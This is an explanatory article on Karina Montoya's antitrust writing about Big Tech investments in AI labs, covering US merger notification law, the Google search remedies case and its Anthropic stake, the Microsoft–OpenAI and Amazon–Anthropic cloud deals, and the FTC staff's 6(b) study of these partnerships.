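# Karina Montoya on Big Tech investments in AI labs and antitrust scrutiny

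## Karina Montoya's work and why AI investments can escape merger review

Karina Montoya is a Peruvian journalist and policy analyst who covers competition law, data privacy and the news business at the Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly. Her subjects include the ties between the largest technology companies and AI labs, the companies that develop large general-purpose AI models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The three investors are also the largest cloud providers, renting out the computing power that labs use to train and run their models. None of these investments was an outright purchase, the kind of deal that competition law handles most readily. Much of the dispute is about whether an investment combined with a cloud contract can have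 some of the same effects as a merger.

### Career and writings

Montoya began as a business reporter in Peru, covering infrastructure, banking, telecoms and technology for publications that included *Gestión* and *Semana Económica*, according to *Karina Montoya*, her staff biography at the Open Markets Institute. She took a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University in 2019, interned at Bloomberg News and wrote for IDB Invest, part of the Inter-American Development Bank. By November 2022, when she published *Three Priorities to Rein in Big Tech in Times of Election Denialism*, she was a reporter and researcher at the institute's Center for Journalism & Liberty. The center was renamed the Center for Media & Digital Governance in 2026, and she is now program manager there, according to *Karina Montoya*, her author page at Tech Policy Press.

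Montoya generally argues that a company that dominates one market can use advantages newcomers lack, such as data, cash and products people use every day, to extend its power into the next. In *Antitrust and AI news converge and get local*, published in December 2024, she urged reporters to learn how technology companies active in several businesses can use the data they already hold to "entrench their power in nascent markets". She also treats investments as a way to do this, and has written about a third way, Microsoft's bundling of services. In a 2025 article summarized by the Open Markets Institute, she called for public oversight of Google's AI investments as part of the remedy in the search monopoly case.

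Montoya's December 2024 article for the journalism site Nieman Lab mentions the labs only in passing. She describes OpenAI as "backed by Microsoft" and groups it with Perplexity, an AI search company, as one of the newer firms that seek deals with news publishers while publishers sue them over copyright. By contrast, she saw hardly any chance for publishers to bargain with the older giants, among which she named Amazon, Google and Meta. The article thus treats OpenAI as having its own bargaining position, which is a little hard to reconcile with any claim that Microsoft's money had already made it an arm of Microsoft. Amazon has since reportedly agreed to pay *The New York Times* about $20 million a year, which weakens her remark about the older companies. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) includes that figure in a survey of such deals. Montoya also asked whether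 a publisher's deal with one AI company would limit its journalists' use of another company's tools. That concern about exclusivity is still relevant, and it applies to cloud contracts as much as to news.

A month later, in January 2025, Montoya reviewed the Biden administration's record in *Antimonopoly Under Trump 2.0*. The review doesn't discuss AI labs, but it bears on them indirectly because it covers the officials who decide which deals to examine. Montoya credits Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, with dramatically rewriting the Merger Guidelines, which explain how the two agencies judge deals. She warned that the next administration might undo these gains at the federal level. On paper, they survived at least its first year. The guidelines stayed in force through 2025, according to Wolters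 Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, and every big monopolization suit against a large technology company remained active. Her colleagues, however, are scathing about how vigorously the agencies apply the guidelines. Hanley, in the institute's bulletin, *The Corner Newsletter*, describes a run of weak settlements in 2025 and 2026 that he attributes to lobbying of the White House.

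Her longest work on AI is the 2026 report *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, which she wrote with Courtney Radsch, the center's director. It describes the market in which AI companies pay for news and other content, based on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups. According to Price's summary, OpenAI has signed about 35 publishers, while Microsoft has opened a content marketplace with eight invited publishers. The summary discusses the two companies as separate buyers and doesn't link Microsoft's stake in OpenAI to the terms either one offers.

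The licensing work does describe how a large company can gain a hold over a market without owning the other firms in it. Radsch explained this in her own article on the report, Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). Google and Microsoft build AI products that draw readers away from news sites, and they increasingly control the channels through which publishers might earn licensing money instead. She argues that they do this through scale, data and technical standards, without the formal exclusivity agreements that regulators could easily challenge. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), she added that big companies entering this market bring built-in demand from their own AI systems and can tie the marketplace to their other services. She also said they may buy up competing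 startups. Montoya co-wrote the report, but Radsch put the argument in these terms.

The Open Markets Institute followed in November 2026 with *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as shopping or booking travel. Its argument is close to Montoya's, but her authorship is unconfirmed, so the argument is best credited to the institute and to George Colville, who presented it to the public as joint work. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, lists 29 Google products around the company's Gemini assistant and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, and marks which of them steer users to the company's own services or share data with the assistant. The list illustrates the bundling part of the leverage argument. It shows that the companies have the opportunity to use their products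 this way, but not that users have lost the ability to leave, and Colville himself describes the monopoly as a future risk.

On the British and European reviews of the AI partnerships, no article by Montoya has come to light.

### What US merger law covers

Montoya worries about de facto consolidation, in which firms combine their economic power through investments, contracts or hiring, without a formal merger. For example, a cloud provider can invest in an AI lab, which needs enormous amounts of computing and spends much of its money on that provider's cloud. The provider then builds the lab's models into its own products, which gives the lab revenue and gives the provider a reason to want the lab to do well and stay. Each step is an ordinary commercial transaction, but together they can prevent the lab from leaving. Small stakes may add up as well. Tech Policy Press' *Big Cloud Is Building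 Power Via Pervasive Investments* describes a less visible, cumulative dependence that Microsoft, Amazon and Google build by investing across many companies. The three control two thirds of the cloud market.

Dependence falls short of a merger. After a merger, one management sets prices and plans for both firms. A lab with an outside investor may go on competing with that investor, and Anthropic took money from two rival cloud providers. The label is therefore not enough to judge a particular deal without examining its terms. US law gives the authorities two separate tools for that, which are easy to confuse.

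Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to acquire "the whole or any part" of another's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The words "any part" cover minority stakes, which are holdings of less than half of a company. The word "may" means that the government can act before the harm happens. The section applies to acquisitions of any size, but it exempts shares that a buyer holds solely as an investment, provided the buyer does not use them, by voting or otherwise, to lessen competition.

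The other tool is premerger notification. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report certain deals to the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days, before closing them. The basic threshold for a deal's value rises most years and has been $133.9 million since February 2026. For deals worth up to about four times that amount, the duty to report also depends on the size of the two companies. The duty covers only acquisitions of assets, shares that carry a present right to vote for directors, and controlling interests in entities that are not corporations, such as partnerships and limited liability companies. Companies need not report a deal that falls outside these categories, whatever its size.

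The agencies can challenge a deal that was never reported, because the Clayton Act's prohibition applies whether or not anyone had to file. The 1976 act also expressly allows them to challenge a reported deal later if they didn't act on the notification. In the classic case, du Pont, the chemicals company bought a 23% stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold the carmaker paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake broke section 7 because it gave du Pont an edge over other suppliers in winning General Motors' business. The AI deals are fairly similar, since a cloud provider that invests in a lab is also a supplier buying into its own customer. One difference is that du Pont's shares carried votes.

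The current Merger Guidelines, which Montoya praised, have a section on partial ownership that lists three ways a minority stake can hurt competition. The investor may influence how the other firm competes, compete less hard itself because it shares in the other firm's profits, or learn the other firm's commercial secrets. All three are plausible for a cloud provider that sells its own AI models and hosts a rival lab's. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and any of these effects would still have to be proved.

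Late challenges are also hard to win. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, because the agency had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly. The FTC sued under monopolization law rather than section 7, and Meta had notified the agencies of both deals, but the case shows how much a technology market can change while litigation is pending. It therefore matters whether the agencies review a deal before it closes or years later.

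### How the investments went unreported

By January 2024, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, Google had committed $2 billion to Anthropic, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Google's commitment was about 18 times the merger notification threshold of $111.4 million in 2023, when Google and Amazon struck their deals. *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns*, a Bloomberg report (Nylen, 2024), gives differing reasons why the companies did not have to file.

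Nylen writes that Microsoft did not report its investment because it did not amount to control of OpenAI under US law, and because OpenAI was a nonprofit. She adds that acquisitions of non-corporate entities go unreported whatever their value. The actual rule is a little narrower, in that a buyer of an interest in a non-corporate company must file only if it gains control. The notification rules define control as a right to at least half of the company's profits, or of its assets if it is wound up. Microsoft's money went into a profit-making company of this kind beneath the nonprofit, so Nylen's two reasons are connected, because OpenAI's legal form made control the test for filing.

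That definition does not cover influence. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon took him back. According to Nylen, the episode exposed how inextricably the lab and Microsoft had become linked. By then, Microsoft had rebuilt nearly all of its products around AI tools that run on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft could have had a great deal of influence over OpenAI without having a duty to file. Montoya's kind of argument depends on that influence, and the missing notification is not evidence against it.

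Amazon and Google used convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, usually when the borrower next raises money from investors. Until then, the lender is a creditor with no vote for directors, so it has not acquired anything that counts under the notification rules. As Nylen explains, the duty to notify arises only at conversion. Even then, if the new shares carry no vote, the investor can become a part-owner of the lab without having to report it.

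Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, accused the companies of structuring their deals to avoid notification. The form of the deals does not prove this, because startups often use convertible notes to postpone agreeing on a valuation, and an AI lab's value was very hard to estimate in 2023. The companies' purpose matters legally because the notification rules require the agencies to disregard any device the parties adopt to avoid a filing. But the FTC would need evidence of that purpose to use the rule, and the companies hold the documents that might contain it.

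So in January 2024 the agency had to use its 6(b) power to order the companies to provide information. This power lets it study a market without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it may use what it learns to open an investigation. Slaughter said that a study is no substitute for "appropriate enforcement".

Critics think that even studying these deals was premature. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, objects that authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain opened investigations and contemplated preemptive action in a young market with thousands of new startups, before identifying any significant harm to competition. This objection is weak as a matter of legal principle, since section 7 has always covered what a deal may do, but it has more force as a complaint about evidence. A prediction that an investment will weaken competition has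 to rest on facts such as who votes, who sees whose plans, where the lab must buy its computing, and whether it can leave. The public knew very little of this in early 2024, and neither Montoya's leverage argument nor Barnett's skepticism can supply the missing facts.

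## Google's stake in Anthropic and the search monopoly case

The US government's attempt to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic grew out of a lawsuit about search engines. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 other states and territories followed with a similar suit. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google had paid Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* on the final judgment calls these deals "exclusive distribution agreements". They left rivals with fewer queries, and so with less data about which results people want. Google's better results brought in more advertising revenue, which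 allowed it to outbid everyone else when the default agreements were next negotiated.

AI was marginal in the 2024 ruling, in which Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, counted two mentions of ChatGPT and none of Anthropic. The labs came into the case only when the court turned to remedies. On November 20, 2024, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its AI investments, and make no new AI investments. The ban covered "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product", according to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*. A search access point is anything from which a user can start a search, such as a browser. The department reasoned that AI companies might enter the search market, since people ask chatbots questions they once typed into Google. Google's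 investments would then make it a part owner of its competitors.

Under the Supreme Court precedents that the department cited, a remedy should end the illegal monopoly, take away what the company gained from it, and leave no practices likely to produce another monopoly. AI stakes could fall under the second aim, as purchases made with monopoly profits, or under the third, as a route to another monopoly. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, objected that the ban reached well beyond the browser and Android contracts that the judge had found anticompetitive. According to TechNet's *Legal Update*, Google argued that the department had contradicted itself by defining the search market narrowly, without AI products, to prove the monopoly and then aiming much of its remedy at AI.

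### What Google owns

Google held 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, a figure that was secret until *The New York Times* obtained court documents. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* reports that Google had invested more than $3 billion over several rounds and planned to add $750 million in convertible debt in September 2025. Google could own no more than 15% and had no votes, board seats or right to send an observer to board meetings. Anthropic had agreed to the cap in 2023, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*.

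These figures predate another large Google investment, reported in April 2026, and should not be read as the current size of the stake.

On paper, Google had almost none of the formal power considered first under merger law. It could still decide whether to join the next funding round, and a lab that needs a lot of money may be reluctant to displease such an investor. The ownership terms do not show that Google ever used such influence.

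### Montoya's case for oversight

Montoya first set out her view in late 2024, in a statement published as the Open Markets Institute's *Justice Department's Proposed Remedies for Breaking Google's Monopoly Over Online Search*. She said enforcers have a duty to stop existing monopolistic behavior and to "prevent future abuse where possible". She praised the department for combining structural remedies, which change what a company owns, with behavioral ones, which change how it acts. Together, these remedies would keep Google from monopolizing the AI systems expected to power its future search products.

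Most of the statement is about data. Montoya supported a proposal to make Google open its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its results, to other companies on equal terms. She expected Google to use privacy as an excuse for holding data back. The department's answer was that Google could not use or keep any data it refused to share on privacy grounds. Montoya thought this measure alone could break Google's dominance over data, which is a bold claim for a provision whose details were still undecided. The statement doesn't mention Google's stakes in AI companies.

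In March 2025, Montoya called Google's payments to Apple "low-hanging fruit" in *DOJ Sets Record Straight of What's Needed to Dismantle Google's Search Monopoly*. She saw a harder problem in the web of dependencies by which Google locks in users, creators, publishers and advertisers. Google might also use its "ill-gotten gains" to protect its monopoly or build new ones, and she listed public oversight of its AI investments among the remedies for this risk. A sale of Chrome would cut the dependency between the browser and the Android operating system. After the remedies hearing, Montoya rejected Google's warnings about a sale in *It's Time To Imagine Chrome Without Google* and argued that it would help innovation and security.

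Testimony at the hearing, held in April and May 2025, gave some support to her view that Google can carry its advantages in search over into AI. According to Microsoft testimony cited in the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), Motorola wanted to preinstall Microsoft's Copilot assistant on some of its phones, but Google threatened to stop all its revenue-share payments. The department also said that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, handled almost thirty times as many searches as Perplexity in December 2024. An OpenAI witness attributed the summaries' large lead over ChatGPT to distribution.

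All this evidence is about how Google distributes its own AI products. It does not show that Google's money changed how Anthropic competes, and neither Montoya's statement nor her article of March 14, 2025 names Anthropic. The case for overseeing the investments therefore relied more on inference than the case for policing the contracts did.

### From forced sale to advance notice

On March 7, 2025, the Justice Department, now under the Trump administration, withdrew its proposal for the forced sale. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) attributes the change to evidence gathered since November suggesting that a ban on AI investments "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department said it was still concerned that Google might use its capital to gain influence over AI companies, so it asked that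 Google give advance notice of investments in, collaborations with or acquisitions of actual and potential competitors in search and search ads.

Montoya counted this among the "significant compromises" in the revised plan, but she defended it. *A Brand New Internet?* gives her two reasons. Tactically, a milder request would make it harder to believe Google's claim to the court that the department mainly wanted to harm it. She also argued that notice would be useful in itself, as a "special vigilance framework" alongside the ordinary premerger notification rules, which many acquisitions by big technology companies escape.

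Montoya saw value in the duty to give notice, which she described as covering partnerships and joint ventures as well as purchases, and as applying when Google expanded an existing deal. It would have covered the $750 million planned for September 2025 and, most likely, the April 2026 investment. Notice would have given the department information and time, but no new grounds for blocking a deal. Montoya did not say what the authorities should do with what they learned.

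Montoya was a little generous to the Justice Department in her other March article. She counted public oversight of AI investments as part of the core that the department had kept from its November plan, but that plan would have left Google with no AI investments to oversee.

Kate Brennan, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, took the opposite view of the same change. Brennan (2025), in *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds*, called notice "a significantly weaker provision" and the forced sale "bold and necessary". She argued that large companies gain control of competing AI firms through investments and partnership terms, that only the largest can afford such expensive and risky investments, and that Google pays for its own with profits from the search monopoly. A remedy meant to take away the fruits of the violation should therefore, in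 her view, take away these investments too. Her reasoning follows more directly from the legal aims of a remedy than Montoya's defense of notice does. However, it is hard to trace the investments to monopoly profits, because Google earns profits from several businesses and achieved some of its success in search lawfully.

Brennan blamed the change on the new administration's friendliness toward AI companies. Mintz called the change the first concrete sign that the two administrations differed on how closely the department should regulate AI. The timing is consistent with both this explanation and the department's own, since Anthropic had told the court in February how much a forced sale would hurt.

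Brennan and Montoya disagree less than these verdicts suggest. Brennan called the rest of the package encouraging, and Montoya never claimed that notice was as strong as a sale. Radsch's view was similar to Montoya's. In the Open Markets Institute's *Trump DOJ Advances Google Chrome Divestiture Remedy*, she was "relieved" that the court would still examine Google's use of AI and disappointed only by the provisions on data.

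### Anthropic's objections

In February 2025, while the forced sale was still under consideration, Anthropic asked to be heard in the case. The limits on investment "would have serious consequences" for the company, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. Mintz, which describes the company without naming it, lays out the argument that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder to develop products and keep up with the leading labs. Under this argument, the sale would also help Anthropic's much larger rivals, "creating the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to cure. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI startups.

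After the department dropped the proposed sale, it urged the judge to dismiss Anthropic's request, Law360's *DOJ Says Anthropic View Of Google Search Fix Is Now Moot* reported. Anthropic still objected to the notice requirement, but Judge Mehta denied its request, as Perlman (2025) reported on April 4 in *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*. On May 9, Anthropic filed a brief as an outside party with the industry groups Engine Advocacy and TechNet. They argued that the notice requirement would discourage Google from investing in smaller AI companies, and that without such partnerships only the largest technology companies would remain at the frontier. techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* quotes the argument that the proposals "would harm, not benefit, AI competition".

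Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its first objection is persuasive. Buyers bid low when they know that the owner has to sell, and a low price for 14% of a company can depress the price of its next share issue. Its objection to the notice requirement is much weaker, because giving notice could do harm only if the delay or the scrutiny made Google hesitate. Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law and Economics predicted wider damage, telling Reason magazine that the remedies would discourage venture capital investment in AI in general and that they lacked a tight causal connection to the offense.

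The Justice Department responded in May 2025. Its *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025) urged the judge to extend the remedies to generative AI, so that the technology could "rise or fall outside the shadow of Google's search monopoly". Its proposed findings of fact addressed the claim that notice would deprive the labs of funding, citing testimony by Google's own economic expert, Lorin Hitt, that "there seems to be a lot of money floating around in AI" and that data, talent and computing power were available from many sources. On that basis, AI companies would not lack resources if Google had to report its investments first. The department's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) added that Google could keep investing, under obligations similar to premerger notification.

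This was a good answer to Anthropic, but it fits poorly with the wider argument. If labs can easily raise money elsewhere, Google's capital gives it less influence over them, which was the department's stated reason for wanting notice. The answer is also in tension with Brennan's premise that only the largest companies can afford to back AI labs. Google's side had a similar inconsistency, since its expert described a market with plenty of capital while Anthropic described grievous harm from losing one investor. Both accounts can be true if the harm comes from a sudden forced sale rather than from losing the money over time, but that is again a reason to oppose the sale, not the notice requirement.

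### The ruling and the appeals

In his remedies decision of September 2, 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or impose the notice duty. The Congressional Research Service's summary, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), lists the duty among the rejected proposals as "an investment reporting requirement" but gives no specific reason for its rejection. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, noted how often the judge found the government's proposals "unrelated to" Google's anticompetitive conduct or not "tailored to fit" it. The notice duty was open to that criticism because the 2024 ruling rested on default contracts, not investments. The softer request may still have made the department look more reasonable, as Montoya expected.

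The judge would probably have rejected a forced sale of the Anthropic stake too. Because structural relief is so severe, he required evidence of a significant causal connection between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly. He found that evidence too weak to justify a sale even of Chrome, which carries a fifth of US searches, partly because lawful conduct such as good search quality had also played an important role. Google's minority stake in Anthropic is less closely connected to the illegal conduct than Chrome is.

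Montoya's side did well on the question of whether a search remedy may take future AI developments into account. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," the judge wrote, as quoted by Lima-Strong. He accepted that tens of millions of people were using chatbots, including Claude, to find information they would once have searched for. He also said the remedies proceedings were as much about keeping Google's dominance from carrying over into generative AI as about search itself. His ban on exclusive contracts therefore covers the Gemini app and Google Assistant as well as search and Chrome. Google must also share some of its index and user data with qualifying competitors, which can include AI companies. This is a narrower version of the data remedy Montoya had supported in 2024.

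He was not persuaded that the carry-over was already happening. The department had argued that Google led in search-related generative AI, but he found the wider market "highly competitive" and saw no distinct advantage for Google's models in accuracy or other technical measures. The evidence also did not show that Google's search data made its AI answers better than its rivals'. Google's share of search had meanwhile fallen from nearly 90% in 2020 to closer to 80%, partly because of AI competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says DOJ Proposal to Monitor Google's AI Investments Would Harm Competition*.

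Montoya's argument still counts somewhat against one part of this reasoning. The judge's list of competitors with "access to a lot of capital" includes Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's capital came from Google. Treating the lab as an independent rival is fair if an investor without voting rights has no influence over it. Whether such an investor has influence was still an open question, and a notice requirement would have helped the department answer it.

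The final judgment followed on December 5, 2025 and runs for six years, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The judge said he was prepared to reconsider banning Google's default payments if competition did not recover. The case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, lists the 2024 monopoly ruling, the remedies decision and the final judgment among the rulings under review, but that list does not show that anyone has asked the court to revive the notice duty. Outside groups were still filing in August 2026, including the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, with its *Amicus Brief* (2026). Under the current judgment, Google can add to its stake in Anthropic without telling the Justice Department, unless the ordinary notification rules apply.

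## Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and the FTC study

Montoya's most detailed article about Microsoft, *Microsoft’s Monopoly on Bing Search Data* (July 2, 2025), is mainly about its search engine, Bing. In it, she argued that Microsoft was pushing other companies toward its cloud and AI tools by using data they need. She cited Microsoft's contract with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples of the same behavior. The FTC had already studied both contracts, and its findings can be used to check her claims.

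### Bing data and the Azure cloud

An AI model is trained on a fixed body of text, so its information starts to go out of date as soon as training ends. To answer a question about today's news, an assistant queries a search index and gives the model the current web content it retrieves, along with the user's question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It works well only with a large and fresh index, which few companies have. Montoya writes that Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT rely on Bing's index, while Google's AI products use Google's own.

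For years Microsoft sold smaller companies access to Bing through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software request data from another's. It raised the prices over two years. Then, on May 12, 2025, it announced that it would close the APIs on August 11, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft to Retire Bing Search APIs, Promote Azure AI Agents*. The replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and customers have to build at least part of their AI systems there. The new tool also determines when and how to ground a user's question, which customers used to decide themselves.

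Montoya puts the new price at $35 per 1,000 queries, up from $10 to $25, an increase of 40% to 250% depending on the old rate. A small assistant that sends a million queries a day would cost nearly $12.8 million a year in fees, up from between $3.7 million and $9.1 million. The comparison is a little rough because the new fee covers the grounding system as well as the search data included in the old one.

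She calls the change a tie because a customer who wants Bing's data must now also take Microsoft's grounding system and its cloud. That description is accurate, but to win a tying case a plaintiff generally has to show that the seller has market power over the product customers actually want, and Bing is a distant second to Google in search. Montoya's argument works better for a narrower market, the sale of index data to other companies. She names Brave, You.com and Mojeek as remaining suppliers but considers their indexes far less robust. If she is right, small AI companies have no comparable alternative. She gives no figures on how many of them moved to Azure or gave up, and she acknowledges that larger customers such as DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, kept their long-term licenses.

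Montoya thought the proposal to open Google's index would bring some relief, but she expected Microsoft to use Google's data to improve its AI products while keeping its own index largely private. She closed with a more radical idea from Subbu Vincent of Santa Clara University, who asked whether high-quality search indexes could be public infrastructure.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it first invested. Switching to another provider would have been slow even without a contract. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its software to Azure 17 months later, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. By October 2024, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI.

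By the time Montoya wrote, Microsoft had given up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any additional computing business before going elsewhere. This can discourage other cloud providers from bidding, since preparing a large bid is expensive and Microsoft could still take the work.

That example was out of date within four months. On October 28, 2025, the two companies announced new terms (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal and supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft's stake in the new company was about 27%, valued at roughly $135 billion. It would have been 32.5% without the dilution from OpenAI's latest funding rounds.

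In the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. This commitment supports Montoya's broader point about dependence, even though her example no longer applied and OpenAI was now free to place new orders with other suppliers. Her account leaves out that a customer of that size also has some power over its supplier.

Other terms kept OpenAI tied to Microsoft. Companies building OpenAI's models into their own software through its API still had to use Azure until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level of AI with broadly human abilities. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in November 2023 that Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared. OpenAI had no comparable position with regard to Azure.

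Under the agreement, Microsoft also "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies it had previously accepted some limit on doing so. Such a limit would restrain competition more directly than anything in Montoya's article, because it would have kept a very large company from competing fully with the lab it had invested in. Removing it weakens the case that the two are consolidating.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on April 27, 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). Microsoft said in its copy of the announcement that OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Azure is still OpenAI's primary cloud and normally gets new products first. The two rounds of changes suggest that Microsoft's hold on OpenAI can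 loosen as well as tighten. They don't show that OpenAI is independent, since Microsoft is still a major shareholder and supplier and still receives part of its revenue.

### Amazon and Anthropic

Montoya's other example has held up better. She wrote that Anthropic had to use Amazon Web Services (AWS) as its primary cloud provider and Amazon's chips for its models. Amazon had invested $8 billion by November 2024, when Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner. In April 2026 the companies announced that Amazon would invest another $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more later, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

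Amazon rents out its Trainium and Inferentia chips through its cloud but doesn't sell them. The software that developers use to program them works on no other chips, so a lab that builds its systems around Trainium would have to rewrite its code to move to another cloud provider.

Amazon is Anthropic's primary cloud provider, but Anthropic has also used Google's cloud throughout. In November 2025 it added Microsoft as a third large supplier, committing to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon made a similar deal with Microsoft's partner OpenAI in February 2026, agreeing to invest up to $50 billion.

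These cross-investments weaken the case that each lab depends on one cloud provider. A lab with several suppliers can make them compete for its business, and no single investor can easily cut it off. The investments do less to ease concerns about the market as a whole, because the same few companies now own parts of both leading labs and collect cloud revenue from them. A new cloud provider would find it hard to win either lab as a main customer while these commitments last. Montoya's article predates all these deals, but they fit her concern about the collective power of the three large cloud providers.

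### What the FTC staff found

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their agreements and internal analyses for a 6(b) study of the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. The FTC said its commissioners had voted 3–0 for the study and that the companies had 45 days to respond.

Barry Lynn, who heads Montoya's Open Markets Institute, was "thrilled" by the FTC's investigation. In *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*, he said the best way to avoid threats to democracy and prosperity was to "strike at the root". Two months earlier, the institute had called for a clear separation between the large platforms and the ownership of AI technologies. That proposal goes further than anything Montoya wrote about the Microsoft–OpenAI and Amazon–Anthropic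 partnerships in July 2025.

The FTC's technology staff published their report on January 17, 2025, using company documents from before October 2024 and later public information. To protect trade secrets, they often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a given term without naming it. The report is therefore better evidence of what such deals can contain than of the terms of any particular one.

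FTC staff found that the cloud providers held significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights, and Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were reportedly capped at $92 billion under the structure at the time. Internal documents showed that some of the companies saw a full takeover of the lab as a possibility, while others were less receptive.

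A provider could influence a lab without voting rights. At least one provider's executives had a right to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one agreement gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until giving it up in 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff added that these rights varied in how they were used and in how much they could affect a lab's daily operations.

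Some agreements favored the investor's cloud over the lab's own sales. In at least one partnership, the lab could sell directly, but it could not release a new model through its own API before the model was available on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. This prevented the lab from using quality or early access to win customers away from its investor. Of the terms described in the report, these are the closest to what Montoya means by self-preferencing.

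The labs also had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". In September 2023, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, as much as Amazon had at first agreed to invest. It committed at least $3 billion to Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google was then publicly known to have invested. Running data centers is expensive, but the providers keep their shares as well as the revenue. One provider had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but the documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider put the chance of a large cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership.

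The FTC study found that one provider saw its partner lab's weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and that at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. A provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future computing needs. At least one planned to train its own models on the lab's output, and at least one saw the partnership as a stopgap until its own models became competitive. All three cloud providers develop models that may compete with their partner labs' models, and the Merger Guidelines warn about this kind of access to a rival's secrets.

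Both sides benefited. The labs got engineering support, access to many business customers, and discounts on computing, some of which were much bigger than those advertised to the public.

### Possible harms and the dissents

In a separate, later section on "areas to watch", the staff suggested that a provider might limit the computing available to labs other than its partner, that contracts and specialized chips could make it harder for a lab to leave its provider, and that providers could use confidential information to build competing products. They did not find that any of this had reduced competition. They wrote that such a finding would need evidence from other companies in the market and was beyond the scope of the report.

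There was some evidence of scarcity. One provider admitted in 2023 that it could not supply a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing. But AI chips were in short supply across the industry at the time, and the document does not show that the provider held capacity back to protect its partner lab.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, used firmer language than the report. In the FTC's press release, she said the report showed how such deals could make switching hard, keep essential resources from startups and expose confidential information in ways that harm competition.

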